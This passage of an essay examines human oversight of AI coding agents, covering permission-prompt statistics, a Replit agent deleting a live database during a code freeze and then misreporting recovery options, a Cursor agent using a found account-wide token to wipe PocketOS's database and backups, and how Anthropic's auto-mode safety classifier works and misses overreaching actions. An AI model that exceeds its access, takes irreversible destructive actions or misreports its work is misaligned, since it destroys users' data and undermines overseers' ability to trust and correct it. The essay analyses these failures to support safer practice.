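Users can also supervise an agent while it works. Claude Code originally asked for permission before most commands and edits, unless the user switched these prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

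Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who complete 750 sessions within a few months may also attempt harder work that needs more correction.

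People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can resolve an ambiguity before it causes a mistake, but Anthropic's data don't show whether the agent asked them at the right moments.

The measured rate of user pushback is much higher when researchers also count corrections made between turns. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected in 44% of turns. Only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. Many users therefore filter the agent's work, although they can object only to the problems they notice.

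Permission prompts are a poor way to catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

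The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but low stakes alone would not explain why refusals fell as the session went on. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product with the automated check. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts switched off.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some probably changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan also lets users spot a misreading of the request before the agent writes any code. They can seldom spot one from a single command to edit a file or run a test.

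### When agents destroy data

Most of a coding agent's mistakes can be undone because the repository keeps every earlier committed version of the code, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database does permanent damage. Anthropic used a model to classify individual agent actions taken through its public API, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some irreversible actions are harmless, so this figure doesn't measure damage.

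Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because no later check can restore data that has no copy. The interval formula doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that the only loss from a late check is the time to redo some work.

In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the product. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data.

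The agent's closing messages were therefore unreliable even about the damage. It also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Its access to production data, the data that real customers use, is a better explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete that data. Replit then automatically separated development databases from production ones.

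A similar incident in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article by Abdelwahab from the hosting company Railway, reports that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token, which works like a password for programs, gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the production database.

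Railway's website would have delayed such a deletion for 48 hours, but its API carried it out immediately. The command also appeared to delete the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because one unconfirmed command could remove both the data and the backups.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It leaves out that Railway later restored the database, a recovery Tom's Hardware also reports.

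*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) includes a case in which Claude Code tried to move some folders, failed, and then deleted the originals. The user had no backup and lost five project directories.

### Backups, permissions and rollback

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it too. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of anything that could destroy the original. In practice, this requires storing copies under a separate account whose password or token the agent never has. Restoring a copy from time to time shows whether the backup works before anyone needs it.

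Limited permissions prevent some mistakes. Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment, but PocketOS had one for the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broad token the easiest to choose. If the token had worked only on a test copy, the agent could have misunderstood the task in the same way but could not have reached the production database.

Telling an agent not to do something doesn't block it from doing so, as Replit's code freeze showed, and a permission rule may not work as its settings suggest. In another case from *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Google's Gemini CLI listed fourteen rules against certain commands as active, but the agent still deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) twice. Users can test a rule by having the agent attempt the forbidden action on something disposable.

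Teams often discover only by luck that an agent has too much access. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who, to work faster, had switched off approvals for their agents on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so no data was lost, but nothing in the system would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

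Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice it. Railway now also holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours. Replit keeps deleted databases for seven days, according to its release notes (Palmer, 2025).

Teams can release new code with similar caution. In a staged release, a team first runs the new version on a test copy, then gives it to a small share of users and watches for errors before releasing it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back to the previous version. A rollback restores the program but not the data. If a faulty version recorded wrong prices for a day, those prices stay in the database until someone corrects them.

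An automated check can also stop a dangerous action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In an early test, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

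In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Whether people will have to keep checking

Cuadron and Gupta argue that users should check the agent's work on every request that later work depends on. Their best evidence is that agents fail more often on code with an unnoticed mistake, that a mistake repaired after one failure message no longer harms later work, and that agents do only slightly better than chance when they review finished code. But they expect this checking to become unnecessary once agents can reliably certify their own work.

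*Who Approved This?* cites the software researcher Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will supersede human code review. One argument for this, which Bhati makes, is that if a person must read every line, a team can't produce more code than its people can read. Bhati also cites the study by Demirer and colleagues mentioned earlier, which associated autonomous agents with 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Review may be a bottleneck, but testing, coordination and limited demand for new software could also explain the gap.

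Human reviewers also miss problems. The reviewers of the original changes in Foresight-SWE missed every defect the benchmark tests for, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a model found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

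Automated tests can do some of the checking if something also checks the tests. Bhati describes TestGen-LLM, a system at Meta that keeps generated tests only if they run, pass reliably and cover code that existing tests missed. In one evaluation, only 25% of the generated tests increased coverage, but engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations across Meta's trials. Having agents write more tests seems to achieve little on its own. Bhati also cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved.

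The best evidence for automated checking concerns dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than finished code. Any check that has access to a command to delete a database can flag it as dangerous. But in the earlier example, whether an order of exactly 50 euros should get free shipping depends on what the shop's owner wants, and neither a second agent nor a better model can work that out from the same ambiguous request.

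No experiment described here measures how well people would do at that harder job. Cuadron and Gupta tested only models on their pairs of correct and wrong implementations. A person who saw only the request and the code might do no better than the models' 53%, but the person who wrote the request might do much better by trying out the feature.

Companies differ on whether agents may approve code changes. *Who Approved This?* reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but can't approve one, whereas GitHub's reviewing agent can. Bhati proposes matching the amount of review to the risk. A documentation change would get very little, while a dangerous change would get independent tests, a security check and a gradual release. This would save reviewers' time, but risk isn't always visible in advance. Claude Fable 5, for example, broke two earlier features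 of lkml after being asked only for a function to handle lists.
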